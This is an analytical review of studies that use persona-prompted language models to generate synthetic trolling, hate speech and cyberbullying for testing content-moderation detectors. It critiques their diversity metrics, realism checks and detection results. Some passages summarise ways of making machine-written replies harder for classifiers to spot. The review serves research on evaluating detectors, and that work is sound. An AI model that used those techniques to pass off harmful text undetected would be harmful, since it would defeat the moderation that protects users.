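The set that Shen's team generated from simple prompts is a natural comparison, and Zhang and colleagues' texts are slightly more varied. Zhang and colleagues measured the mean distance between texts that the same model wrote about the same group. This distance averages 0.525 for their eight generators and 0.507 for the six in Shen's set.

The small gap is partly due to OPT, the old Meta model that tends to write fragments. It has the highest distance of all, 0.758, because disconnected fragments have little in common. Without OPT, the average for Shen's set drops to 0.457 and the lead grows from 0.018 to 0.068. Other measures have the same flaw. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) points out that Self-BLEU doesn't measure quality, so a model that generates gibberish could score very well on it.

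The choice of generator affects how varied the text is at least as much as the persona does. Scores for Zhang's generators range from 0.449 for Mistral to 0.577 for Gemini. Dolly, an older open model that generated text for Shen's set without personas, scores 0.565 and would rank third among Zhang's generators.

Zhang and colleagues pooled the generators and compared the two sets group by group. Their own set averaged 0.580 and Shen's 0.512. They say theirs was more varied for 32 of the 34 groups, but the table shows 31. They also say they compared only hateful texts, but the table lists 11,021 of their texts about atheists, and the six judges labelled only 872 texts about atheists as hateful. Their sample therefore probably mixed hateful and harmless text, which would tend to be more varied than hateful text alone.

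The vocabulary comparison is more reliable. In equal samples of 7,838 texts of similar average length, Zhang's set contains 32,976 different words, 22% more than the 27,132 in Shen's. Elsewhere, the paper reports that its vocabulary is nearly double Shen's in samples of 5,000 texts. That is hard to believe, because Shen's vocabulary would have to double when the sample grew by 57%.

### The area of a t-SNE map

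Lee and colleagues base their strongest claim about variety on a t-SNE map, which places embeddings on a plane so that neighbouring ones stay close together. They measured the area of the map's convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points.

| Set | Content | Map area | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's persona comments | trolling | 151.99 | 0.920 |
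| ELF-HP | trolling | 135.35 | 0.923 |
| ELF22 | trolling | 134.95 | 0.932 |
| CADD | abusive language | 133.01 | 0.893 |
| Qian-Reddit | hate speech | 118.29 | 0.826 |
| COVID-HATE | hate speech | 112.61 | 0.615 |
| MT-CONAN | hate speech | 90.06 | 0.755 |
| Qian-Gab | hate speech | 89.86 | 0.776 |
| CONAN | hate speech | 53.99 | 0.599 |

The persona comments cover the largest area, and Lee and colleagues conclude that they are more diverse than the human-made sets. But by mean distance, the persona comments rank just behind the two trolling sets. The two measures also rank other sets differently. COVID-HATE covers a quarter more area than Qian-Gab, although its texts are much closer together on average.

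Where they disagree, the area deserves less trust because of how t-SNE works. For each point *i*, the program turns distances into the probability that another point *j* is its neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²).

Here *d_ij* is the distance between the embeddings of points *i* and *j*, and the sum runs over all points other than *i*. The program sets σ_i separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity. The program then moves the points on the map until their closeness there matches these probabilities as well as possible.

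Because σ_i adapts to each point's surroundings, t-SNE spreads out crowded regions and shrinks sparse ones. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) maps two clusters, one ten times as dispersed as the other, and they come out about the same size. It concludes that such a map doesn't show the relative sizes of clusters. This problem also applies to Lee's comparison of areas.

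*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows a more basic problem, which is that sets with very different spreads can have the same map. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies every term in the formula's numerator and denominator by exp(−C / 2σ_i²). This factor cancels, so the probabilities and the possible maps stay the same. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance. A set with cosine distances of 0.1 within clusters and 0.2 between them can therefore have the same map as a set with distances of 0.6 and 0.7. The second set is far more spread out, but the area of its map doesn't show this.

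*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) proves that if all points are equally far from each other, the best possible t-SNE map puts them all in the same place. A set of completely unrelated texts could then have an area of zero on the map. Bergam and colleagues add that when distances are nearly equal, tiny changes to them can lead to any map t-SNE can produce, and that many real datasets with high-dimensional embeddings have nearly equal distances.

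The area of a convex hull depends on the few outermost points and includes any empty space between them, yet Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't show a point as extremely far from all the rest. The scale of a map is also partly arbitrary. *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized* (2024) notes that it varies greatly between mapping methods. A t-SNE layout can also change with the perplexity and sometimes between runs. Lee and colleagues don't report the perplexity, the number of texts from each set, or whether all the sets share one map.

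The mean distances support the more modest claim that the persona comments are about as varied as trolling comments collected from real users. That would still be a good result for machine-written text. But the comments reply to real threads on many subjects, and the range of subjects alone could keep them far apart. The table has no row for comments written without personas, so it doesn't show how much of the variety comes from the simulated users.

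### Profiles and strategies

To separate the effects of a persona's profile and its strategy, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 comments on each of three threads, using prompts with no persona, only a profile, only a strategy, or both. Without a persona, the comments on each thread form tight clusters on a t-SNE map. Adding either a profile or a strategy visibly spreads the clusters out. Lee and colleagues conclude that both contribute to variety.

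This is plausible. The map preserves some information about which comments are neighbours, so when clusters break up, some comments have probably become less like the others on the same thread. But the map can't show which half adds more variety, for the same reasons that its area is unreliable. A small table of the mean distance between comments in each thread, for each of the four prompts, would have answered the question.

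Lee and colleagues provide a little more evidence about profiles. They generated 100 comments per user type on each of ten threads. On average, only 23% of the vocabulary was common to newcomers, regular users and longtime users, and roughly a third of each type's words appeared in neither of the other two. But two batches of 100 comments from the same user type would also each contain many words that the other lacks, so without that comparison the figures don't show that user type makes a difference. Comment length also varied with user type, and longer comments contain more distinct words.

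### Detailed personas and short ones

Lee's profiles are full biographies, with a job, a home town and habits, on the assumption that detail helps. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested a version of this assumption on harmless creative writing. They took 100 writing prompts and 100 personas from PersonaHub, then shortened each persona to its first clause, so that "A PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". Models answered each prompt as the detailed persona, as the short one, and with no persona.

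One measure of variety is the compression ratio, the size of the text divided by its size after a standard program compresses it. Repetitive text compresses well, so a lower ratio means more variety. The results below are for prompts that limited the length of the answer.

| Model | No persona | Short persona | Detailed persona | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.57 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
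| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.29 | 2.24 | 2.20 | 2.51 |

Personas made the text slightly more varied, but adding detail to them made no difference for Llama and very little for DeepSeek-V3. Limiting the length increased Llama's variety more than any persona did, since its ratio was 2.77 with neither a persona nor a limit. On some measures, personas reduced variety. With the length limit, Llama repeated long phrases across its answers slightly more often with personas than without. DeepSeek-V3's answers varied less in length with a persona, and least with a detailed one.

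Kambhatla and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3's answers with detailed and short personas had an average cosine similarity of 0.79, and that longer writing prompts gave higher similarity. They suggest that detailed instructions override the persona. This could well apply to Lee's prompts, which contain a whole thread, a strategy and several example comments as well as the profile.

The study's findings may not hold for harmful text. Even its detailed personas are only one sentence long, far shorter than Lee's biographies, and a persona's grievance may shape hateful text more than a persona's job shapes advice about day trips. Still, the findings suggest that teams should try one-line personas before paying to generate 3,000 biographies.

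It also helps explain why Zhang's gain looks so much larger. Kambhatla's baseline uses 100 different writing prompts once each, so its text is varied even without personas. Zhang's prompts are all for the same kind of statement about the same 34 groups, so the persona is almost the only source of variation. Lee's main test is closer to Kambhatla's because the threads vary, while the test with 100 comments on one thread is closer to Zhang's. How much variety a persona adds seems to depend heavily on what else changes between prompts.

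Reusing one persona can reduce variety. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite a set of prompts either without a persona or as the same persona every time. They scored variety as 1 minus Self-BLEU, computed on single words. The score was 0.592 without a persona. It fell to 0.580, 0.565 and 0.553 with three of the four fixed personas, and rose to 0.633 with the fourth, a yoga instructor. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop for two of the personas to elements that recur in every prompt from the same persona. This explanation makes sense, though the drops are small compared with the variation between the models they tested.

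The number of texts per persona may matter. Lee's 3,000 profiles supply about one comment each per generator. Zhang's personas write up to 68 monologues each per generator, and Kumar's 19 personas average more than 800 posts each. None of the three teams reports how similar a single persona's texts are, although they could calculate this from data they already have.

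## How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Varied comments can still be unlike anything real users write. To check the resemblance, researchers ask people to tell machine text from human text, train a classifier to do the same, or compare how simulated and real users behave. Text can pass one of these checks and fail another. Lee and colleagues did none of them. Their five readers judged whether comments were harmful, not whether a person or a model wrote them. Most of the evidence about their design therefore comes from studies of similar models in similar settings.

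### What readers notice

Zhang and colleagues mixed synthetic texts with real posts from HateXplain. Annotators who didn't know the source guessed whether a person or a machine had written each text, and rated how natural it sounded from 1 to 5. They judged 59.0% of the synthetic texts and 77.5% of the real posts to be human writing. The two rates would be equal if the annotators couldn't tell the difference. Overall they were right 59.2% of the time, somewhat better than guessing. The synthetic texts averaged 4.06 for naturalness and the real posts 4.47.

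The comparison doesn't separate authorship from genre. Zhang's texts are short monologues by a character, so an annotator could have spotted some of them because people rarely post monologues. A better comparison would have used monologues that people wrote to the same instructions. Adding machine text written without personas would also have shown whether personas make the text more natural.

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) compared human and simulated text in the same genre. For each real Reddit discussion, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o wrote one on the same topic, with the same length and structure. Participants saw the two side by side and picked the one they thought was human. In the final data, 203 participants made 1,205 choices, and 61% were correct. Participants were correct more often when the simulated discussion came from GPT-4o (66%) than when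 it came from Llama (56%). Longer discussions were not reliably easier to identify.

Bouleimen and colleagues point out that the participants' error rate of 39% exceeds the 30% traditionally associated with passing the Turing test. But guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so the participants did notice something, if not much. To find out what, the team analysed the answers of the 58 participants who got at least 80% of their choices right. About half mentioned tone, such as missing sarcasm or humour, 21% mentioned formality and 14% mentioned politeness.

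The 58 people who reached 80% may not have been especially perceptive. Participants made about six choices each, and if everyone had the same 61% chance of being right on each choice, around 50 would still have reached 80% by luck. Their explanations are plausible but closer to the views of ordinary readers than of experts.

Lee's team used GPT-4o and a slightly later version of the same Llama model, also on Reddit threads, so the models' comments probably look fairly human when read one at a time. However, Bouleimen's models wrote ordinary discussions without personas, and a model that does this convincingly may still be unconvincing when it plays a troll.

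### What classifiers pick up

Classifiers are much better than people at telling simulated users' writing from real users'. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models imitate particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit by writing one-sentence replies to real messages. For X, the team used 250 users with 20 replies each. The prompt included a persona description that ChatGPT had written from 100 of the user's earlier replies. The team then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and machine replies. Its accuracy on replies it had not seen never fell below 85%.

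Pagan and colleagues tried to make the replies harder to spot by adding one improvement at a time:

| Change | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add a persona description | little change, sometimes a slight rise |
| Add ten of the user's own replies | falls by about 2 to 6 points |
| Add related earlier posts by the user | falls by about 2 to 10 more points |
| Train the model further on users' replies | varies, with a rise for some models |
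| Choose the most human-looking of 20 replies | usually falls by 5 to 10 more points |

After these efforts, the classifier still identified machine text with 70–80% accuracy. The first row matters most for persona-based tests. Lee's and Zhang's teams describe their simulated users but give the generator no samples of those users' writing. The example comments in Lee's prompts come from other people and illustrate a strategy. If Pagan's result also holds for these tests, the descriptions may make the text more varied without making it more like human writing.

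The study also found that models tuned to follow instructions were easier to spot than their untuned versions. This is a problem for persona-based tests, which rely on models that follow detailed instructions. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was no more human-like than the small ones.

Pagan and colleagues also examined which features distinguished the machine text from human text. Toxicity was among the most useful for nearly every model, and the machine replies also differed in how much emotion they expressed. Better prompts fixed some superficial differences, such as the number of emojis and hashtags on X, after which average word length became the strongest stylistic sign of machine text. They did less to reduce the differences in toxicity and emotion. The difference in toxicity is a problem for tests of harmful-content detectors, because toxicity is close to what those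 detectors measure.

Making the generated replies harder to spot also made them less similar to what the real users had said. Pagan and colleagues measured this by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the generated and real replies. With the best prompts, the median fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. Choosing the most similar of 20 replies raised the similarity well above its starting point, but this requires already having the real reply, and it didn't consistently make the text harder to spot.

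The trade-off is a serious problem for predicting what a particular person will say, but it matters less for testing a detector. Two people answering the same message would say different things, so a reply can be realistic without matching the one a real person wrote.

The results from readers and classifiers are compatible, because a reader judges a few texts with no training, while a classifier can learn slight tendencies from thousands of labelled examples. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) similarly describes generated posts on X as plausible individually but distinguishable from real posts by consistent patterns.

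### Too polite or too toxic

Some simulated users are more toxic than the people they imitate, although readers describe generated discussions as too polite. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X. Six models from three families replied to the same tweets as the real users. The models received only a score for the user's political leaning in one condition, and the user's name, bio and 30 of their tweets in the other.

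Perspective gave about 5% of the real users' replies a toxicity score above 0.6. Models given only a user's political leaning wrote few replies above that level. When models were given the 30 tweets, toxicity rose, and Google's models exceeded the human rate. So whether simulated users are more toxic than real ones depends on the prompt and the model.

Nudo and colleagues also compared each generated reply with the 30 tweets in its prompt. If *t* is the reply's toxicity and *r_j* is the toxicity of tweet *j*, the reply's percentile is

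P(t) = (number of tweets with r_j ≤ t) / 30.

A reply at least as toxic as 24 of the tweets is at the 80th percentile. Faithful imitations should fall above the 50th percentile about as often as below it, but replies from nearly all the models tended to fall above it. Replies from Google's models were often at least as toxic as the most toxic tweet the model had seen. The evidence would be stronger if the team had ranked the users' real replies in the same way, because people may be ruder in political arguments than in their other tweets.

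The models exaggerated other features too. Only about 13% of the real tweets contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, while over 49% of Mistral's replies contained them. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did. When DeepSeek imitated politically neutral users based on their tweets, only 13% of its replies were neutral. Nudo and colleagues call this tendency to overdo a user's most noticeable traits "generative exaggeration."

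Lee's comments may contain a harmless version of this. For instance, the military history enthusiast brings up North Korean hackers in the K-pop thread. A real enthusiast could do that, but would presumably leave the hobby out of most comments, whereas a generator that has just been given a profile may tend to use it every time.

Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, simulated social media users with a model that had no safety training and compared the toxicity of its posts with that of real Reddit comments. How closely the two matched depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 1.37 when the prompt didn't mention toxic language, 0.57 when it allowed toxic language, and 0.07 when it included an instruction to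 adjust toxicity to the user and the situation.

Fidone and colleagues chose the third prompt because it fitted best, so the close fit isn't independent evidence of realism. The links between personality and toxicity are a better check. More agreeable people were less toxic in both the real and the simulated data, with rank correlations of −0.18 and −0.32 respectively. The correlations were −0.11 and −0.16 for conscientiousness, and 0.04 and 0.07 for neuroticism. All three simulated correlations have the same sign as the real ones but are stronger, which is consistent with exaggeration. Part of the difference may come from measurement, though, because the model reads each simulated user's traits directly from the prompt, while a real person's scores only approximate their character.

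These studies suggest that models are too polite by default but can become more hostile than real users when the prompt gives them hostile material to imitate. It's hard to predict where a persona-based test will fall between these extremes. Lee's prompts contain examples of trolling, but GPT-4o's comments are often mild enough that most detectors don't flag them. Researchers have to measure whether the text is too polite or too hostile for each generator and prompt.

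### Playing the villain

Trolling often requires deceit, which models seem to act badly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had language models play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model looked for behaviour that didn't fit the character and gave each lapse a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T,

where *D* is the sum of the severities, *D_m* is the worst single lapse and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for the greater chance of a lapse in a long dialogue.

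The average role-playing score fell from 3.21 for heroes to 3.14 for good but flawed characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The drop from flawed characters to egoists was the largest, so selfishness lowered scores more than the further step to malice. Models that were good at ordinary conversation were not reliably good at playing villains. GLM-4.6 scored highest in villain roles, with 2.96, ahead of several models that rank higher as general chatbots.

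The overall decline is clear, but its cause is less certain. Yi and colleagues attribute it to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. The penalties for different kinds of villain offer some support, since hypocritical and deceitful villains received some of the largest, 3.55 and 3.54, compared with 3.33 for cruel ones. But these differences are small, and loyal characters received larger penalties than manipulative ones at every level where both appear, even though safety training would hardly suppress loyalty.

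The claim that models replace manipulation with open aggression also rests mainly on one example. In a scene between two scheming rulers, GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats. Claude's scene was probably not typical, since with the penalties in that scene, each of its characters would need about 13 turns to reach the model's average score for villains.

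If the pattern is common, it would affect some strategies in Lee's tests more than others. A model could play "aggression" well enough but turn a subtle attempt to derail a discussion into an obvious attack, which would make the test too easy. This doesn't always happen. GPT-4o kept the remark about plastic surgery indirect, perhaps because the strategy's description asked for subtlety and the prompt included examples. Nobody has scored Lee's comments for how faithfully they carry out their strategies.

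### Acted and generated bullying

Kazemi and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of harmful behaviour. They compared the machine-written chats in SynBullying with ten "authentic" chats containing 2,192 messages. Teenagers wrote the authentic chats on WhatsApp while playing assigned roles in the same four scenarios. The study therefore compares human role-play with machine role-play, and real bullies may behave differently from both.

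As with the real teenagers, all three models made bullies and their supporters more toxic than victims, and each role wrote roughly the right share of the messages. The models varied more in how closely they matched the level of abuse. Averaged over the roles, Llama's toxicity scores differed from the teenagers' by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's differed by 0.16, mostly because they were too low, and Grok's by 0.18 because they were too high.

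Profanity followed the same pattern. Kazemi and colleagues define the profanity rate as swear words per 100 words. The rate for bullies was 8.73 in the teenagers' chats, 8.91 in Llama's and 37.64 in Grok's, while GPT-4o's bullies hardly swore. It would be extraordinary for more than one word in three to be a swear word, so the figures may instead be the percentage of messages that contain one.

The table shows some of the finer differences. For the last two rows, three raters scored short extracts from 1 to 5 without knowing the extracts' sources.

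| Measure | Teenagers | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's supporters: defending or apologising | 25% | 71% | 81% | 99% |
| Bullies' supporters: humour | 16% | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| Extracts that contain bullying | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Plausibility of the roles | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.40 | 4.71 |
| Realism of the interaction | 4.38 | 4.11 | 4.36 | 4.04 |

The simulated participants kept more closely to their roles than the teenagers did. In the teenagers' chats, the victim's supporters gave orders and made accusations more often than anyone else, including the bullies. In Grok's chats, they did almost nothing but defend. Bullies' supporters joked less in all three models' chats than in the teenagers'. A detector that has trouble with mocking humour would therefore be tested on less of it in the synthetic chats.

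The timing of toxicity also differed. In the teenagers' chats, it was high at the start, peaked again around the middle and then declined. GPT-4o and Llama loosely followed this pattern, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.49, but Grok's correlation was −0.33.

Raters found the roles in Grok's chats more plausible than those the teenagers had played, which is a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of realism. A bully who behaves as people expect may look more convincing than a real teenager, who jokes, loses interest or changes the subject. The differences in ratings were also small, and the raters agreed barely more often than chance would predict on the two scales, largely because they gave nearly everything a 4 or 5.

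GPT-4o failed to produce bullying in a third of the extracts, while judges in Lee's study called 97% of its trolling comments harmful. These results seem to conflict largely because the studies used different definitions. Kazemi's raters applied the usual definition of cyberbullying, whereas Lee's judges counted a single provocative remark as harmful.

Ten chats are a small sample of teenage behaviour, and one scenario has only 130 authentic messages from two chats. The statistical tests treat each message as a separate observation, although messages in the same chat influence each other. Large differences, such as Grok's swearing, are probably due to the models, but some of the smaller ones could be due to which teenagers took part.

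*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a whole social network whose users are all AI agents. As in an earlier study of people, most toxic posts came from many moderately toxic users rather than a few extreme ones. But toxic agents were less inclined to follow one another than toxic people were, with a coefficient of at most 0.10 for this tendency, compared with 0.20 among people. Tests that use single comments can't reproduce such group patterns, so a detector that also considers who a user associates with would need a different kind of test.

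### Plausible cases and typical ones

Lee and colleagues could reply that much of this criticism doesn't apply to their work. They aimed to create scenarios that may occur in real data, and they don't claim that their comments are typical.

This reply, like Paglieri and colleagues' case for including rare users, is sound when the aim is to show that a weakness exists. A harmful comment that the detector misses shows a weakness even if a classifier could recognise the comment as machine-written, because moderators have to deal with harmful comments whoever writes them.

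Every detector misses some harmful comments, so showing that one does is a modest conclusion. It's more useful to learn that a detector regularly misses a certain kind of comment, such as polite provocation, but only if real users write such comments. If real trolls who use the strategy "antipathy" nearly always add slang or an insult, and simulated ones never do, a detector could miss most of the simulated comments and still catch most of the real ones. Lee's human study doesn't rule this out, since a comment can be harmful without being something a troll would write.

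The reply doesn't protect any claim about how often a detector fails on a platform. The detection rate there is

R = Σ w_s r_s,

where *w_s* is the share of the platform's harmful comments that use strategy *s*, and *r_s* is the detection rate for real comments of that kind. Reweighting the results by strategy can correct the shares, but the detection rates still come from simulated comments.

For example, suppose that 80% of a forum's harmful comments are aggressive and 20% are digressions. A detector catches 50% of the simulated aggressive comments and 10% of the simulated digressions. If the simulated comments have the same 80/20 mix, the estimated detection rate is 42%. But if real aggressive comments are blunter than the simulated ones and the detector catches 90% of them, the true rate is 74%.

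Grok's exaggerated swearing would probably make a detector look better than it is, but simulated users can also be too polite. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated customers in customer service conversations were too polite, wordy and cooperative. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of those from real customers. The AI agent under test succeeded with 63.6% of the real customers but with up to 77.8% of the simulated ones. Politeness made that agent's job easier, but it probably makes harmful content harder to detect.

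Comparisons between detectors can mislead even when simulated trolls use a realistic mix of strategies. If one detector relies heavily on swear words and another on context, testing them on unusually polite trolls will make the second look better. That ranking is correct for polite trolling, but it might be reversed on a forum where most of the abuse is crude.

Lee's team could check how well their results carry over to real comments, because their threads come from an archive that also contains the real replies. Judges could apply the same definition of harm to those replies and sort the harmful ones by strategy, and the team could then compare each detector's performance on real and simulated comments that use the same strategy. Harmful replies are rare, so the judges would have to read many threads, but even a few hundred examples per strategy would reveal a gap as large as the one in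 the forum example.

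## How existing detectors score on the synthetic text

Lee and colleagues ran four detectors on their simulated comments: the first two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. On average, the detectors flagged 13.5% of GPT-4o's trolling comments, compared with 24.2% and 28.7% in two sets of trolling comments by real users. Other studies report much higher detection rates for synthetic text, sometimes above 90%. But some of the detectors in those studies also flagged a large share of the harmless texts, and Lee and colleagues did not check whether theirs did the same.

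### Simulated trolling

All four detectors used a threshold of 0.2. This applied to Perspective's toxicity score and to Llama Guard's probability of answering "unsafe". OpenAI's service counted as flagging a comment if any of seven scores, covering sexual content, harassment, hate and violence, exceeded 0.2.

The first two columns of results are for the trolling by real users, and the other three are for persona comments from each generator.

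| Detector | ELF22 | ELF-HP | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 15.1% | 21.6% | 5.7% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 12.1% | 13.9% | 10.2% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.9% | 30.6% | 18.3% | 26.0% | 15.0% |
| Perspective | 44.0% | 48.6% | 19.9% | 24.2% | 16.2% |
| Average | 24.2% | 28.7% | 13.5% | 18.2% | 11.9% |

ELF-HP is the best comparison, because the six trolling strategies come from it and the detectors received its comments in the same format. The detectors missed 71% of these human comments, so most of their low score on the simulated comments comes from being bad at catching trolling, whoever writes it. Their average is a further 11 to 17 points lower on the simulated comments.

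About half of that further drop comes from Perspective, which flagged 49% of the ELF-HP comments but only 16–24% of the simulated ones. The other detectors show smaller gaps, and some disappear when the simulated comments are compared with ELF22 instead. OpenAI's service flagged 26% of both ELF22 and Llama's persona comments, and Llama Guard 2 flagged 12% of both.

Detection rates also depended on the generator, and all four detectors had their highest rate on Llama's comments. Standard deviations over five runs were about half a percentage point or less, so this difference is unlikely to be noise.

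The results don't show whether the personas made the comments harder to detect, because Lee and colleagues report detection rates only for the comments with personas. GPT-4o's comments without personas might have been just as hard to detect. The team already has such comments and could settle the question by running the same four detectors on them.

### Simulated abuse

Detection rates were higher when Lee and colleagues replaced the trolling strategies with four categories of abuse. These categories come from CADD, the collection of abusive Reddit comments, so CADD is the natural comparison. The second column gives the range over five sets of hate speech.

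| Detector | Five hate speech sets | CADD | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 58.6–98.5% | 50.3% | 20.3% | 45.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 34.8–86.7% | 43.8% | 0.77% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 87.9–99.1% | 68.4% | 36.1% | 60.1% | 37.7% |
| Perspective | 94.7–97.3% | 90.2% | 64.8% | 69.2% | 60.1% |
| Average | 69.4–94.4% | 63.2% | 30.5% | 45.9% | 34.5% |

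These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main table gives slightly different rates for GPT-4o, which average 31.1%. It also wrongly gives 83.89% as the average for Qian-Reddit, one of the hate speech sets. The four rates for that set average 78.28%, as the appendix reports. The correction slightly narrows the gap between that set and the simulated comments but doesn't affect the overall result.

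Comparing the simulated comments with the five hate speech sets makes the simulated comments seem harder to detect than they are. On average, a quarter of the requests were for profanity aimed at nobody, which isn't hate speech. The detectors also received different context. For the two sets by Qian and colleagues, one from Gab and one from Reddit, they received the conversation before each comment, so they could flag a comment because of hate in somebody else's post. For the simulated comments, they received the forum name, title and opening post of an ordinary Reddit thread.

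CADD avoids most of these problems, and the simulated comments were still harder to detect than the text in CADD for every detector and generator. For the comments Llama generated, though, Llama Guard 2 alone accounts for half of the 17-point gap in the average.

Llama Guard 2 flagged 0.77% of GPT-4o's abusive comments, or about 23 of 3,000. It flagged 10.2% of GPT-4o's trolling, even though trolling should have been milder. The other three detectors all flagged abuse more often than trolling.

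Leftover refusals can't explain Llama Guard 2's low flag rate. GPT-4o refused many of these requests, so some refusals could have remained in the data. But Perspective flagged 64.8% of the comments and presumably wouldn't flag a polite refusal, so at most about 35% could be refusals. Even if that many were, Llama Guard 2 would have flagged only 1.2% of the rest.

Lee and colleagues don't discuss the figure. It may reflect a peculiarity of Llama Guard 2, so an average that includes it warrants some caution. The other three detectors averaged 40% on GPT-4o's abuse and 70% on CADD, which is still a large gap. A bigger uncertainty is that the abusive comments may not all have been harmful.

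### The missing false positive rate

Lee and colleagues call their measure accuracy, but all the texts they scored are supposed to be harmful, so it is the detection rate. They don't report how often the detectors flagged harmless comments at the same threshold.

This makes the low rates hard to interpret. At a threshold of 0.2, Perspective flagged 20% of GPT-4o's trolling comments. The published results are consistent with it also flagging 3% of the ordinary comments in the same threads, or 18%. At 3%, a flag would be a useful sign of trolling and could help moderators decide what to read first, but at 18% they would learn almost nothing from it.

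A single threshold also isn't equally strict for all four detectors, because a score of 0.2 can mean different things for each. Becker and colleagues found that the threshold giving the best F1 varied substantially between their detectors. Changing the threshold made little difference to some, such as Detoxify and TweetHate, but more to Perspective and OpenAI's newer moderation model, because many of their scores fall in the middle of the range. In Lee's study, Perspective flagged more of GPT-4o's comments than any other detector did, which could mean that it is better at recognising harm or only that it gives higher scores to everything.

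Lee's team could easily have measured false positives, because they already had the helpful comments from their human study and plenty of real ones in their Reddit archive.

### Posts for and against hate

Kumar and colleagues tested detection on text written with and without personas, and included harmless posts. Their detectors were five general language models that read a moderation policy and labelled each text as hate, misinformation, self-harm, sexual or safe. The models are now old. Three come from OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT era, and the other two are small open models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Mistral 7B.

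The first column of results is for the 60,000 hateful statements written without personas. The other columns are for posts in which a persona agrees or disagrees with a statement from a subset of 600. The last column is 100% minus the published accuracy.

| Detector | Hateful statements detected | Agreeing posts detected | Disagreeing posts misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-xl | 95.0% | 92.3% | 69.9% |
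| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 91.0% | 70.3% |
| ChatGPT | 93.3% | 91.9% | 67.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | not tested | 96.9% | 80.5% |
| Mistral 7B | not tested | 85.9% | 47.1% |

Personas lowered the three OpenAI models' detection rate for hateful posts by only 1 to 3 points. Kumar and colleagues conclude that persona-based text is more challenging, but even this small drop could partly come from which 600 statements they selected. The type of hate mattered far more. Among the statements written without personas, the three models detected about 80% of the ironic ones and at least 94% of every other type, such as threats and stereotypes.

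The models did much worse on the posts that disagree with hate. Kumar and colleagues don't say which label they counted as correct for these posts, but it must be "safe", since none of the others fits. A wrong answer would then mean that the model labeled the post as harmful, probably as "hate" in most cases but possibly as "misinformation". The paper doesn't break the errors down.

This looks like severe over-flagging, unless many of the posts really were harmful. Kumar and colleagues labelled each post by the opinion they had told the persona to express. The prompts asked for subtle disagreement, so some posts may have been ambiguous. Three judges checked 100 random texts and found 98.3% of the labels correct. But if the sample came from all of the roughly 99,700 texts, it would have included only about seven posts disagreeing with hate.

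Bad labels are still unlikely to explain error rates of around 70%. The examples the paper prints, such as the post defending Asian people, are plainly harmless. Four of the five models also did poorly on posts debunking conspiracy theories, classifying at most 31% correctly, while ChatGPT classified 82% correctly. The models seem to have reacted more to a post's subject, or to the claim it was answering, than to what the post said about it.

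The over-flagging also makes the high detection rates less impressive. Phi-3 detected 96.9% of the agreeing posts, the highest rate of the five, but it also misclassified 80.5% of the disagreeing ones. Mistral had the lowest detection rate and made the fewest mistakes on disagreeing posts. It may simply be less likely to label any post harmful, though Kumar and colleagues see its result as promising for handling hate speech from personas. On a forum with 100 posts agreeing with hate and 100 opposing it, ChatGPT with this policy would flag about 92 of the agreeing posts and up to 68 of the opposing ones, silencing many of the people who were arguing against the hate.

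### Hate speech from simple prompts

The set by Shen and colleagues contains 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless texts, which six models wrote from simple prompts without personas. Three teams have since tested detectors on it, so it offers the best comparison between old and new detectors. The table includes their results. The results for Llama Guard 3, a later version of the detectors that Lee's team used, come from Zhang and colleagues. The false positive rates are calculated from the published counts, precision and detection rates. The F1 scores are for hateful texts only, so the teams' results are comparable.

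| Detector | Tested by | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 |
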